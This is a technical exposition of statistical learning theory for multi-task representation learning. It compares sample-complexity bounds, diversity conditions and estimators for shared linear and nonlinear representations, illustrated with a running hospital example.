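The factor 1/ν turns an error on the source tasks into a bound on the error for a new task. The number of samples a learner needs also depends on how fast the source error falls with more data.

Some published rates bound the excess risk on the target, which is a squared prediction error, while others bound the angle error ‖P⊥B‖, the sine of the angle between the true and learned subspaces. The angle error has to be squared before the two can be compared, so an angle error of √(dr/N) and a squared prediction error of dr/N describe the same accuracy. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that with an angle error of δ, least squares on the learned features has an excess risk of order δ² + r/m if m exceeds r by a logarithmic factor.

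The rates below omit constants, logarithms and the noise variance. Rates without ν assume that the source heads have length about 1 and are spread about equally across all directions, so that ν is about 1/r.

### Minimizing the pooled loss

The rate dr/N + r/m of Du and colleagues describes the exact minimizer of the pooled loss, averaged over random target heads. For a fixed target, their bound is

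dr²/N + r²/n + r/m.

The trace argument explains the two larger terms. Fitting dr + Tr parameters to N samples gives an average source error of about (dr + Tr)/N. The error on the worst target can be 1/ν = r times as large, or dr²/N + Tr²/N. The second term equals r²/n because N = nT. With d = 1,000, r = 10 and 50 source tasks of 20,000 samples each, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.005, while the error on a random target is about 0.01.

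The theorem also requires n to be well above d in every source task. *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (Even and Massoulié, 2025) objects that tasks with so much data no longer need to be learned jointly. That is true of the source tasks, but a target with 100 samples still gains a great deal from a representation learned from them. The requirement does exclude many realistic cases, such as 1,000 hospitals with 50 patients each.

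### Finding the subspace from squared answers

Tripuraneni and colleagues avoid both this requirement and the non-convex minimization with a method-of-moments estimator. Such an estimator computes averages whose expected values reveal the unknown quantities. Theirs has two steps:

1. Compute the d-by-d matrix (1/N) Σ y²xxᵀ over all source samples, whichever task they belong to.
2. Take the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of B̂.

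The method works because large answers, positive or negative, tend to come from inputs that lie far out along the task's weight vector β. Weighting each input by y² therefore stretches the cloud of inputs in the direction of β. For isotropic Gaussian inputs and noise of variance 1, the expected value for a single task is

E[y²xxᵀ] = (1 + ‖β‖²)I + 2ββᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. Averaged over source tasks with heads of length 1, this becomes

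2I + 2B(AᵀA/T)Bᵀ.

The expected matrix has eigenvalue 2 in every direction orthogonal to the true subspace and eigenvalues of at least 2 + 2ν within it. If ν is positive, the top r eigenvectors therefore span the true subspace.

In the hospital example, with half the heads at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), the values are 3 for inflammation, 3 for kidney function and 2 for everything else. With the heads (0.995, ±0.1), they are 3.98, 2.02 and 2. A small random error in the matrix is then enough to make kidney function indistinguishable from the irrelevant directions.

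The random error in the matrix is of order √(d/N). By a standard result, the Davis–Kahan theorem, the angle error is at most about this error divided by the gap of 2ν. With ν = 1/r, that gives an angle error of √(dr²/N) and a total excess risk of

dr²/N + r/m.

The estimator needs only one sample per task if the number of tasks is well above dr², even though one sample is too few to learn any source task on its own.

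However, the method depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. Suppose each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and a task depends only on the first input. The square of that input is always 1, so y² contains no information about which input matters, and the expected matrix is a multiple of the identity.

### What no method can beat

Tripuraneni and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some sets of source heads, every estimator has an angle error of at least the order of the larger of

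√(1/(νN)) and √(dr/N)

with probability at least 1/4, for some true subspace. The second quantity matches a parameter count, since an r-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional space has r(d − r) free parameters. The first comes from two candidate subspaces that differ by an angle δ in the least-used direction only. Switching from one to the other changes the answers by an average squared amount of about νδ², so N samples cannot tell them apart unless Nνδ² is at least about 1.

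The lower bound on squared error is dr/N, and the method of moments achieves dr²/N. These bounds differ by a factor of r, so when r = 10 they leave open whether a learner needs ten times as much source data as the parameter count suggests.

### Averaging within each task first

*Learning with Shared Representations* (Niu, Su and colleagues, 2024) closed this gap for source heads that use all directions about equally. Its estimator splits each task's samples into two halves and averages the vectors yx within each half. With isotropic inputs, each average has expected value β_j, the weight vector of task j. The estimator multiplies one average by the transpose of the other, sums these products over all tasks with weights proportional to sample size, and takes the top r singular vectors of the sum.

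Because the two halves have independent noise, the expected value of the sum is N·B(AᵀA/T)Bᵀ when all tasks have n samples. Unlike the matrix of squared answers, it has no identity term and does not depend on fourth moments of the inputs, so the inputs need not be Gaussian. Averaging also reduces noise before the multiplication, so the pure noise terms in the sum have size about √(Td) + d, compared with √(Nd) + d for the matrix of squared answers. Each hospital would only need to send two lists of d numbers, not its patient records.

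Niu and colleagues allow tasks of different sizes, with at least two samples each, and weight each head by its task's share of the samples when they compute the eigenvalues of the diversity matrix. If λ is the largest of these eigenvalues and ν the smallest, the angle error of their estimator is at most of order

√(dλ/(Nν²)) + √(Td/(N²ν²)),

and no method can guarantee better than

√(d/(Nν)) + √(Td/(N²ν²)).

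The first term of the lower bound is √d times larger than the corresponding term in Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound. The proof compares a very large set of candidate subspaces instead of two, so the samples must provide about d units of information to identify the right one.

When λ and ν are both about 1/r, the two bounds agree, and the optimal angle error is

√(dr/N) + √(Tdr²/N²).

The weighted heads can still be this evenly spread when some tasks have many more samples than others. Niu and colleagues show that this holds for random heads with equal spread in every direction, as long as the largest task has at most about √(T/r) times the average number of samples.

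When the heads are uneven, the first terms of the two bounds differ by a factor of √(λ/ν). For the heads (0.995, ±0.1), with d = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000, the first term is 0.32 in the lower bound and 3.1 in the upper bound. Since a sine cannot exceed 1, the upper bound guarantees nothing here. The lower bound does not contain λ, so it is still unknown whether heavy use of inflammation makes kidney function harder to find or a better method could avoid this effect. Niu and colleagues point to similar gaps in the theory of lasso regression and principal component analysis.

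Their results for non-isotropic inputs also use a different version of the shared-representation assumption. In the usual model, the vectors β_j lie in one r-dimensional subspace. They instead assume this of the vectors Σ_jβ_j, where Σ_j is the input covariance in task j. The two assumptions are the same for isotropic inputs, but when the covariances differ between tasks, either can hold without the other.

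### Spreading a fixed budget over more tasks

The second term of the optimal rate grows with T if the total number of samples stays fixed. The table shows its size for d = 1,000, r = 10 and N = 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

| Source tasks | Samples per task | √(dr/N) | √(Tdr²/N²) | Sum of the two squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
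| 500,000 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The last column is the contribution to squared prediction error. This contribution grows about sixfold from 1,000 tasks to 500,000, although the total number of samples is the same. The two terms are equal when n = r, whatever d and N are. When each task has fewer than r samples, dividing the same total among more tasks increases the error.

This happens because each new task adds a new unknown head. A single answer therefore gives little information about the subspace, but two answers from the same task depend on the same head and can be compared. T tasks of n samples contain about Tn²/2 such pairs, which is Nn/2. The square of the second term is dr²/(Nn), so it is inversely proportional to the number of pairs.

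Too few tasks are also a problem, because they lower ν. But in this example, random heads reach about 80% of the largest possible ν with 1,000 tasks, and the penalty for splitting stays small up to about 10,000 tasks. A learner who can choose the number of tasks should therefore collect enough to cover every direction well and use the rest of the sample budget for more samples from each. Niu and colleagues give the same advice in terms of "elephant" and "squirrel" clients.

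The penalty comes from dividing a fixed number of samples among more tasks. Adding tasks of the same size also increases N, so both terms fall. In simulations by Niu and colleagues with 60 samples per task, the subspace error decreased as the number of tasks grew.

The sharper rate also shows when sharing saves data across the source tasks as a group. Learning T tasks separately takes about Td samples, or 50,000 with 50 tasks in this example. The older rate suggested that sharing takes dr², or 100,000 samples. The optimal rate requires only the larger of dr and √(Tdr²), which is 10,000 here. Since r is at most d and at most T, this requirement never exceeds Td.

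### Learning from one sample, two samples or r + 2

The estimators above can work with one or two samples per task because they assume a linear model and a convenient input distribution. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) makes no assumption about the input distribution. When each task's two classes are separated by a threshold on a weighted sum of r shared linear features, learning the representation requires at least r + 2 samples per task. With sufficiently many tasks, r + 2 samples per task are also enough, even though they are too few to learn an accurate classifier for any single task.

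The difference arises because a hyperplane in r dimensions can split r + 1 points in general position into two classes in every possible way. Almost any representation therefore fits r + 1 labelled samples perfectly, and the data can't identify the right one. With r + 2 points, a hyperplane can't produce every labelling, so a wrong representation will fail on some tasks.

Even and Massoulié study the case of one sample per task and choose the subspace by minimizing the loss over weight vectors that span at most r dimensions. They show that this method can recover the true subspace, but the number of tasks must grow exponentially with r. The method of moments needs only about dr² tasks, but it is specific to linear regression.

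### Gradient descent and other losses

Most practitioners train the representation and the heads together by gradient descent instead of using a spectral estimator. Tripuraneni and colleagues partly justify this practice. They add a penalty to the pooled loss that keeps the representation and the heads at a similar scale, then prove that every local minimum inside a certain region is close to the true subspace. Their proof requires about r⁴ max(T, d) samples, which is 10 million when r = 10, d = 1,000 and T is at most d. It also does not show that gradient descent stays inside the region.

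An algorithm from Ding and colleagues (May 2026) removes the second limitation. It runs plain gradient descent from a small random start until it is near a solution, then adds a penalty of the same kind. If the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is bounded, the number of iterations grows at most logarithmically with problem size.

The error of dr/N is an average over the source tasks. For a fixed target, Ding and colleagues again multiply it by r, which gives dr²/N + r/m. For a random target, they obtain dr/N + r/m. The split-average estimator achieves dr/N for every target, apart from the penalty for small tasks, but there is no comparable guarantee for gradient descent yet. The methods also need very different amounts of data from each task.

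| Method | Samples per source task | Error from the source stage, fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimizer (Du and colleagues) | well above d | dr²/N + r²/n |
| Squared answers (Tripuraneni and colleagues) | 1 or more | dr²/N |
| Split averages (Niu and colleagues) | 2 or more | dr/N + Tdr²/N² |
| Two-phase gradient descent (Ding and colleagues) | about dr | dr²/N |

For d = 1,000 and r = 10, the gradient method needs about 10,000 samples per task, so a million samples are enough for at most 100 tasks. In simulations by Ding and colleagues, the method reached a lower error than three other gradient methods after the same number of iterations.

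Even and Massoulié drop the assumption that the data follow a linear model. They allow any convex loss that meets certain smoothness conditions, such as the logistic loss used in classification, and assume that the weight vectors with the lowest expected loss on each task lie in one r-dimensional subspace. They also assume the learner can estimate the slope and curvature of the loss reliably from samples. Given enough tasks and enough samples per task, minimizing the loss over weight vectors that span at most r dimensions then recovers this structure. Because that constraint makes the problem computationally hard, they also analyse a convex substitute that limits the sum of the singular values of the matrix of weight vectors and can be solved in polynomial time.

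Niu and colleagues extend their upper bound to answers that depend on Bᵀx in a nonlinear way, if the inputs are Gaussian. The same estimator works, with the head α_j replaced by the average of f_j(u)u over Gaussian features u. This average can vanish even when a task depends strongly on a feature. For example, if an answer rises equally as inflammation moves above or below normal, as with f(u) = |u|, the positive and negative values of f(u)u cancel and the task adds nothing to the measured diversity. Inflammation would still show up in the matrix of squared answers, because |u|² = u².

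### When a target has enough data of its own

A target task gains from sharing only if the error in the learned subspace is smaller than the error it would have alone. Learning alone costs d/m. Using the shared representation costs

dr/N + Tdr²/N² + r/m,

and the first two terms do not shrink as m grows. Niu and colleagues conclude that sharing helps when m is well below the smaller of N/r and N²/(Tr²). Once m is well above this value, the target does better by ignoring the source tasks.

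With d = 1,000, r = 10, and a million source samples from 1,000 tasks, the limit is 100,000 target samples. For a target with 1,000 samples, the error is about 0.02 with the shared representation and d/m = 1 with separate regression. With a million target samples, these errors are about 0.01 and 0.001. If the source samples come from 500,000 tasks instead, the limit falls to 20,000. The input dimension d does not affect the limit, because the error from learning the subspace and the error of separate regression both grow in proportion to d.

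Low diversity also lowers the limit. With r = 2 and heads split evenly between inflammation and kidney function, a million source samples are useful to targets with up to about 500,000 samples. If the heads are instead (0.995, ±0.1), the lower bound implies that, in the worst case, the subspace contributes an error of about 0.1 to a target that depends only on kidney function. Once such a target has about 10,000 samples, training on those alone can work as well as using the source tasks.

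## A definition of diversity for general representations and losses

The smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/T is defined only when every head is a vector of r weights. In their general paper, Tripuraneni and colleagues needed a condition that also covers nonlinear heads and representations, and losses other than squared error. In the linear case, the eigenvalue matters because it keeps the target error below a fixed multiple of the source error, so they defined diversity by that inequality.

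### Two differences between representations

Let h be the true representation and h′ any member of the class H that the first stage searches. The task-averaged representation difference is the average loss that h′ adds on the source tasks when each task uses its best head on h′:

D_avg(h′) = (1/T) Σ_j min over f′ in F of E_j[ℓ(f′(h′(x)), y) − ℓ(f_j(h(x)), y)].

Here F is the class of heads, and E_j is the average over data from source task j. D_avg extends the source error from the linear derivation to any loss. It is zero when the heads can undo the difference between h′ and h, or when the only features h′ lacks are ones that no source task uses.

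The worst-case representation difference is the same quantity for the least favourable target:

D_worst(h′) = max over f_0 in F_0 of min over f′ in F of E_0[ℓ(f′(h′(x)), y) − ℓ(f_0(h(x)), y)].

F_0 is the set of target heads the guarantee should cover, and E_0 averages over data from the target task with head f_0. In the earlier table of three sets of hospital source tasks, D_avg is the source error, and D_worst is the target error over all target heads of length 1.

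### (ν, ε)-diversity

The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse over F_0 if

D_worst(h′) ≤ D_avg(h′)/ν + ε for every h′ in H.

The inequality has to hold for every h′ because nobody knows in advance which one the first stage will return.

The number ε allows for targets that depend slightly on a feature the source tasks never use. Suppose every source head is (1, 0), so the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and the only target head is (1, 0.1). Kidney function contributes 0.01 to the variance of the target's signal. Because (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², the target error is at most twice the source error plus 0.02. The source tasks are therefore (0.5, 0.02)-diverse over this target.

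Diversity in this sense also depends on H. If H contained only the true h and one representation that misses both features, source tasks that depend on inflammation alone would be diverse enough, because the wrong representation could not fit them. The eigenvalue does not reflect such restrictions on H.

### From the source tasks to the target

The main result of Tripuraneni and colleagues, Theorem 3, combines three inequalities. Its assumptions are realizability, one input distribution for all tasks, bounded losses and predictions, and limits on how fast the loss and the heads can change.

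1. In the training phase, the fitted model has a training loss no higher than that of the true model, because realizability puts the true model among the candidates. Its expected loss can then exceed the true model's only as far as training losses differ from expected losses. Gaussian complexity limits this difference, and so limits D_avg(ĥ).
2. Diversity converts the limit on D_avg(ĥ) into one on D_worst(ĥ).
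3. In the test phase, the target's excess risk is at most D_worst(ĥ) plus the cost of fitting one head to m samples. The target data played no part in choosing ĥ, so this step is ordinary learning of a single head on fixed features.

For classes with finitely many parameters, the result is an excess risk of order

(1/ν) √((C_H + T·C_F)/N) + √(C_F/m) + ε,

where C_H and C_F measure the complexity of the representation and of one head. The first term is the error from learning the representation and the T source heads. The second comes from the target head, and ε remains however much data the learner has. Learning the target alone would cost about √((C_H + C_F)/m).

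The bound describes how the error scales but is of little use for estimating actual sample sizes. The training-phase bound has an explicit constant of 4,096, so even if the other factors equal 1, N must exceed about 17 million times C_H before the bound falls below 1.

### Separating the representation from the heads

The first step involves the Gaussian complexity of every combination of one representation and T heads. An older result, the contraction principle, covers a fixed function applied to a learned one, but here the learner chooses both. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore proved a chain rule: up to constants and a factor of log N, the complexity of the combination is at most

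L_F × (complexity of H on N samples) + (complexity of F on n samples).

L_F is the largest factor by which a head can magnify a change in the features.

The proof uses covering numbers. It covers H with a finite set of representations, so that every member of H lies within ε₁ of one of them, and for each of these it uses a finite set of heads that covers F to within ε₂. Replacing h with its nearest neighbour in the cover changes a prediction by at most L_F·ε₁, and replacing the head adds at most ε₂. The logarithm of the number of combinations is the log covering number of H plus T times that of F, as in Baxter's count. Two classical inequalities then convert Gaussian complexities into covering numbers and back, which introduces the factor of log N.

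Maurer and colleagues used a related rule with better logarithmic factors, but it contains a term that is not a Gaussian complexity and is hard to bound in general. With the newer rule, a theorist can insert known, separate bounds for H and F.

### When the heads are linear

With linear heads and squared loss, the definition reduces to the eigenvalue condition even if h is a deep network. Let Λ be the r-by-r covariance matrix of the part of the true features that no linear combination of the features in h′ can predict. A task with head α then loses αᵀΛα by using h′. The trace argument gives

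D_avg(h′) = tr(Λ · AᵀA/T) ≥ ν × (largest eigenvalue of Λ),

where ν is the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/T. For target heads of length at most 1, D_worst(h′) is exactly the largest eigenvalue of Λ. The source tasks are therefore (ν, 0)-diverse for every possible h′, provided that F contains the best head on each h′.

Logistic regression, which predicts a probability for a yes-or-no answer, requires one more step. The model computes a score s, the log-odds of "yes". If the true score is s and the model's is s′, the expected extra loss lies between

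(1/8) e^(−max(|s|, |s′|)) (s − s′)² and (1/8)(s − s′)².

When both scores are extreme in the same direction, the probabilities are both close to 0 or both close to 1, so an error in the score hardly affects the loss. Tripuraneni and colleagues limit the lengths of the heads so that most scores are moderate, and conclude that the tasks are (kν, 0)-diverse for some constant k. Their proof gives a k of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for heads of length at most 1 and inputs of variance 1. For Gaussian inputs, using exact tail probabilities in the same argument gives a k of about 0.06.

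With a linear representation and n at least of order d + log T, the excess risk in logistic regression is then of order

(1/ν)(√(dr²/N) + √(r/n)) + √(r/m).

With d = 1,000, r = 10, ν = 0.1 and 50 source tasks of 20,000 samples each, the source part of the bound is about 3.4 without constants, which is well above the 0.69 loss of a model that always answers "50%". Reducing the contribution of the √(dr²/N) term to 0.1 would take about a billion source samples. For linear regression, the bound of Du and colleagues gave a source error of about 0.1 with the original million samples. Much of the gap comes from the square roots. *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) credits Watkins and colleagues (2023) with removing them under an additional smoothness condition on the loss.

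### Deep networks

The second application replaces the linear representation with a network of K layers and tanh activations, again with linear heads and squared loss. Tripuraneni and colleagues require bounded inputs and noise, a limit M_k on the size of the weights in layer k, and features that vary in all r directions. The diversity condition is still on the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/T. If D bounds the length of the inputs, the excess risk is of order

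r M_K⁶ D √K (M_1 ⋯ M_{K−1}) / (ν√N) + M_K⁶/(ν√n) + M_K⁶/√m.

The product M_1 ⋯ M_{K−1} measures the complexity of the network below its last layer. With ten layers and every M_k equal to 2, the product is 512, so the required number of source samples contains a factor of 512², or about 260,000. The target term does not contain this product, but a learner without source tasks would have to offset it using the m target samples alone.

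### One shared score with nonlinear heads

The third application is an index model. The representation is a single weighted sum, h(x) = b·x, and each head is an increasing function of this sum with slope at most 1 and values between 0 and 1. In a hospital, b·x might be a severity score used to predict the risk of intensive care, readmission or death, with a separate task for each outcome. The loss is the absolute error, which makes the fit less sensitive to outliers.

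The heads here are curves, so there is no eigenvalue to use. Tripuraneni and colleagues instead restrict the targets to functions within ε of the convex hull of the source heads. The convex hull is the set of weighted averages of those heads with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Under this restriction, they prove (ν, ε)-diversity with ν at least 1/T.

The factor 1/T is easiest to see when ε = 0 and the noise has median zero. If the target head is Σ_j w_j f_j, the learner can combine the best source heads on h′ with the same weights. The target error is then at most the weighted average of the source errors, because the expected extra loss is a convex function of the prediction error. If w_j is 1/T for every task, the target error is at most D_avg, and ν = 1. But if the target is identical to one source task, all the source error could be on that task, and D_avg would be only 1/T of the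 target error.

If W limits the length of b, D the length of the inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the excess risk is of order

(1/ν)(√(W² tr(Σ)/N) + √(WD/n)) + √(WD/m) + ε.

In the worst case, ν = 1/T and the second source term is T√(WD/n), so n must grow faster than T² for the bound to improve as tasks are added. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that the set of permitted targets also grows with T, and that ν can be much larger than 1/T in particular problems.

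The convex hull condition is sufficient for transfer but not always necessary. Suppose all source heads are flat above a certain severity and the target head is not. The target head may be far from every weighted average of the source heads, but the source tasks could still determine b from the less severe patients, and the target data could be used to fit the rest of the curve. Without a restriction on the targets such as the convex hull condition, nonlinear heads can require far more source tasks.

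### Different inputs and dependent samples

Theorem 3 assumes that all tasks have the same input distribution and that samples are independent. Both assumptions fail in many applications. For example, if each task is to predict the next state of a physical system, the system's dynamics determine the inputs as well as the correct answers, so input distributions differ between tasks and successive samples depend on each other. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) drops both assumptions for nonlinear representations with linear heads and squared loss.

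They define diversity for one target task, with ε = 0, and prove that it holds with

1/ν = μ_X · μ_F.

μ_X measures input coverage. It is the smallest number such that, for every h′ in H and every source task, Λ on the target inputs is at most μ_X times Λ on the source inputs. If the source and target input distributions are identical, μ_X is 1. For linear representations, the constant 1/c from the covariance dominance condition of Du and colleagues can serve as μ_X.

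The number μ_F measures how well the source heads cover the target head. For a single numerical output, it is

μ_F = α_0ᵀ (AᵀA/T)⁺ α_0,

where ⁺ denotes the inverse restricted to directions that the source heads use. The target head α_0 must lie in the span of the source heads. The table gives μ_F in the hospital example.

| Target head | Source heads (0.995, ±0.1) | All source heads (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
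| (1, 0) | 1.01 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 50.5 | no guarantee |
| (0, 1) | 100 | no guarantee |

The reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue is the largest μ_F over all target heads of length 1. Source tasks can still be excellent for a particular target when this eigenvalue is tiny or zero, and μ_F for that target reflects this. Using μ_F also helps when r is larger than the tasks require. If there are 50 features and the tasks require only 10, the source heads may leave 40 directions unused. The smallest eigenvalue is then 0, even though the target needs none of those directions.

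Zhang and colleagues obtain an excess risk of order

(1/ν)(C_H/N + r/n)

times the noise variance when the target also has n samples. This bound has no square roots. It requires n to be at least of order r + C_H/T, multiplied by a factor that grows with the dependence between samples. For a linear representation with d = 1,000, r = 10 and T = 1,000, that is about 20 independent samples per task instead of more than 1,000. Dependence raises the required number of samples but not the error rate, as long as the influence of past samples fades quickly enough.

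### Conditional diffusion models

A conditional diffusion model generates data, such as an image, to match a condition, such as a text description. It starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, the direction that most rapidly increases the probability of the noisy image given the condition. In many systems, a separate encoder first turns the condition into features, and developers freeze this encoder when they adapt the model to new data. In one text-to-image system that Cheng and colleagues list, the encoder has 4.7 billion parameters and the rest of the model has 2 to 8 billion.

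Cheng and colleagues treat the encoder as h and the score network as the head. Their condition is the inequality of (ν, ε)-diversity for a single target distribution, with the error of the estimated score as the loss. They simply assume that it holds. In return, the bound has the rate

(C_H + T·C_F)/(νN) + C_F/m + ε,

plus 1/ν times the smallest average error that the networks can achieve on the source tasks. Because of this extra term, the true encoder and score functions need not belong to the classes of networks that the learner searches.

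They also prove a bound that doesn't require diversity, for source and target distributions drawn from the same environment. The representation's share of the error is C_H/T instead of C_H/(νN), so more samples per task no longer reduce it. The 1/T rate is faster than the 1/√T rate of Maurer and colleagues, but it bounds the error relative to a constant multiple of the smallest achievable error, so the 1/√T limit for error above the minimum itself still applies.

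The rates become very slow when Cheng and colleagues convert errors in the score into errors in the generated distribution. If the condition has d dimensions, the source part falls like N^(−1/(d+2)). Even with d = 10, halving it takes 4,096 times as many source samples.

### Whether the condition can be checked

No one can evaluate (ν, ε)-diversity from source data alone, because its definition contains the true h and the true heads, which the learner does not know, and a maximum over a whole class of representations. Any set of tasks satisfies the definition for some ν and ε, since ε can be as large as the largest possible loss. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper by Tripuraneni and colleagues complained that the quantities "seemed conveniently defined" to make the results follow, but raised the score from 6 to 7 after the authors explained the notion further.

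The objection is fair for the step from source error to target error, which Theorem 3 takes directly from the definition. But with linear heads, diversity follows from a condition on the source heads alone, for any h′ the learner might choose. That condition does not always hold, but it can be proved for heads drawn from a suitable distribution. The objection is stronger for nonlinear heads. For index models the only general value is 1/T, and Cheng and colleagues, who use neural networks as heads, concede that diversity is "hard to verify in practice".

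Even the eigenvalue is hard to measure, because the fitted heads apply to the learned features, not the true ones. Suppose every source task depends on inflammation alone. If the model has two feature slots, the fitted heads will give little weight to one of them, which is a sign that the source tasks may lack diversity. If the designer provided only one slot, the heads will use it fully, and the designer won't be able to tell from them that a target task needs kidney function.

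Another reviewer of Tripuraneni and colleagues' paper asked why transfer works so well in practice after training on only one or two complex tasks, such as ImageNet. Du and colleagues' remark that each class in a classification problem has its own head partly answers this, but whether those heads are diverse enough for a given target has to be tested empirically.

Zhang and colleagues propose estimating diversity for one given representation g, as the ratio

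ν(g) = (average source error with g) / (target error with g),

with the best head for each task. This is less than the definition requires, but the proof of Theorem 3 applies the inequality only to the representation that the learner actually found. Their estimator fits a least-squares head to each task and divides the average squared residual on the source tasks by that on the target. They prove that it converges to ν(g) when the data contain no noise.

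Noise can make the estimate badly wrong, because the residuals include the noise as well as the error from g. Suppose the average source error is 0.001 and the target error is 0.1, so ν(g) is 0.01. If the noise has variance 1 in every task, the estimator converges to 1.001/1.1, or 0.91, and the source tasks look almost perfectly diverse. The estimator also requires labelled target data, which a practitioner could use to test the representation on the target directly.

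## Why nonlinear prediction heads can need far more tasks

With linear heads, r well-chosen source tasks are enough for a positive diversity level over every possible target. For nonlinear heads, the convex hull condition of Tripuraneni and colleagues restricts the targets and guarantees only ν = 1/T. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, asked how many source tasks nonlinear heads need, and what happens when the source and target heads come from different classes. Their ν is the inverse of the one used here, but the formulas below keep the convention that larger is better.

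### When the target head cannot undo a rotation

Suppose a learner has unlimited source data and finds a representation with zero source error. Usually many representations have zero source error, and the learner cannot use the source data to choose among them. If one of them is not optimal for the target, the target error can be positive while the source error is zero, and no positive ν satisfies the diversity inequality with ε = 0. Transfer without bias therefore requires every representation that is optimal for the source tasks to be optimal for the target too.

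Xu and Tewari give an example in which linear source tasks fail this test. The source heads are linear and may span all r features, but the target is h(x) itself, and the learner outputs the learned features as its prediction. The source data determine h only up to an invertible map, and the target has no adjustable head to undo that map.

In the hospital example, the target task would be to report inflammation and kidney function themselves. If the learned features are rotated by 180 degrees, both answers have the wrong sign. The squared error is 4 for each feature, or 8 in total, compared with 2 for always answering zero. This is negative transfer, meaning that using the source tasks makes the learner worse than it would be without them. In this example, fitting a 2-by-2 matrix to a few target samples would be enough to undo the rotation.

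The example fails because the source heads are more flexible than the target head. Xu and Tewari therefore studied the case where the target head is more complex than the source heads.

### Simple source heads support deeper target heads

Suppose the target head has the form

f_0(z) = g(f_1(z), …, f_k(z)),

where z is the feature vector, each of the inner functions f_1, …, f_k could be a source head, and g changes by at most L times the change in its inputs. The inner functions need not be actual source tasks. Theorem 3 of Xu and Tewari implies that if the source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse over their own class of heads, then

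target error ≤ L²k (source error/ν + ε),

plus the cost of fitting the target head to m samples. (They print L without the square, but squared loss squares it.)

The proof treats each inner function as a hypothetical target task. Because the source tasks are diverse, some head on the learned features matches that function with an error of at most (source error)/ν + ε. The k errors add up, and applying g multiplies their sum by at most L².

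For example, a hospital might want to predict the larger of inflammation and kidney function. This target is nonlinear, but it is the maximum of two linear functions, and the maximum has L = 1. If half the source heads are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), then ν is 0.5, and a source error of 0.001 means the target error is at most 0.004.

Corollary 1 applies the theorem to neural networks. The source heads have K_s layers followed by a linear map, and the target head has more layers, K_t. If each layer has r units and the source tasks are (ν, 0)-diverse over their own class, the excess risk is of order

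(rP/ν)(√(C_H/N) + D√(K_s/n)) + PD√(K_t/m).

D is the limit on the size of the features, and P is the product of the limits on the weights in the target head's layers. As in the earlier bounds, the target samples are needed only to learn the head, which is now deeper.

This result fits a common practice, for which Xu and Tewari cite a 2014 system by Oquab and colleagues, who trained a network on ImageNet, removed its last linear layer and added two new layers for object detection. If the source heads are linear, the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/T provides the diversity that the corollary assumes. If the source heads are nonlinear, the corollary gives no way to obtain it.

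### Heads that are zero almost everywhere

For one class of nonlinear heads, diversity can require a number of source tasks that grows exponentially with r. Each head is a single ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

f_w(z) = max(0, w·z − (1 − τ/4)).

The vectors w and z have length at most 1, and τ is a small positive number. The output is positive only if z points in almost the same direction as w. The theorem statement uses a threshold of 1 − τ/2, but the proof uses 1 − τ/4.

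With r = 3, the feature vectors of length 1 form the surface of a sphere. For τ = 0.1, a head with w of length 1 is positive only within 12.8 degrees of its centre w. This region covers 1.25% of the surface, so ten source heads leave at least 87.5% uncovered. A representation could move inputs within the uncovered part without changing the answer to any source task, but a target head centred there would give different answers.

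Xu and Tewari prove in Theorem 4 that, for any set of source heads up to a certain size, there are two representations, an input distribution and a target head such that the wrong representation has zero source error and a target error of τ²/32. The proof places many points on the sphere so that the inner product of any two is at most 1 − τ. No head can be positive at more than one of these points, so T source heads can be positive at no more than T of them in total.

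A small variation on the construction shows why this makes transfer fail. Take two uncovered points u and v. Suppose the true representation sends half the inputs to u and half to v, while the wrong one sends all of them to v. Every source answer is zero under both representations. The target head centred at u gives τ/4 on half the inputs and zero on the rest, and no head can recover this difference from features that all equal v. The excess risk is at least τ²/64. In the original version, the true representation sends every input to u, so the target answer is constant and a head with an adjustable constant could fit it.

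The number of tasks needed depends on how many points fit on the sphere, which the proof does not calculate. The preprint gives the limit as 2^(r log(1/τ) − 1) in the theorem, 2^r log(1/τ) in the next sentence and 2^r in the introduction. The first formula is too large for this argument when τ is small. With r = 10 and τ = 0.01, it gives more than 10¹³ tasks, whether the logarithm is natural or base 2, but a standard volume bound shows that at most about 6 × 10¹¹ points fit.

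The growth is still exponential in r. Comparing the area of a cap with that of the whole sphere shows that at least 2^r points fit whenever τ is at most 0.13. For τ = 0.1, at least 3,500 points fit when r = 10 and 14 million when r = 20. With linear heads, 10 and 20 source tasks would be enough in these two cases.

The lower bound is a worst-case result. In the bad example, all features lie where every source head is zero, so the source answers contain only noise, which a practitioner would probably notice. The outputs are also small, at most 0.025 for τ = 0.1, although multiplying all heads by 40 would raise the largest output to 1. If the features were instead spread evenly over the sphere with r = 10, each head would be positive on fewer than one input in a million, so always predicting zero would be nearly perfect, even for a target that no source task covered. The result is most relevant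 when a target depends on a small region of feature space and many of its inputs lie in that region.

Xu and Tewari extend the result to other activation functions, including the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The heads must be steep enough that the output at the centre of the cap is at least M times as large as any output outside it. Then ν is at most 8/(M − 1)² unless the number of source tasks is exponential in r. With M = 21, for example, ν is at most 0.02.

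### Eluder dimension as a count of tasks

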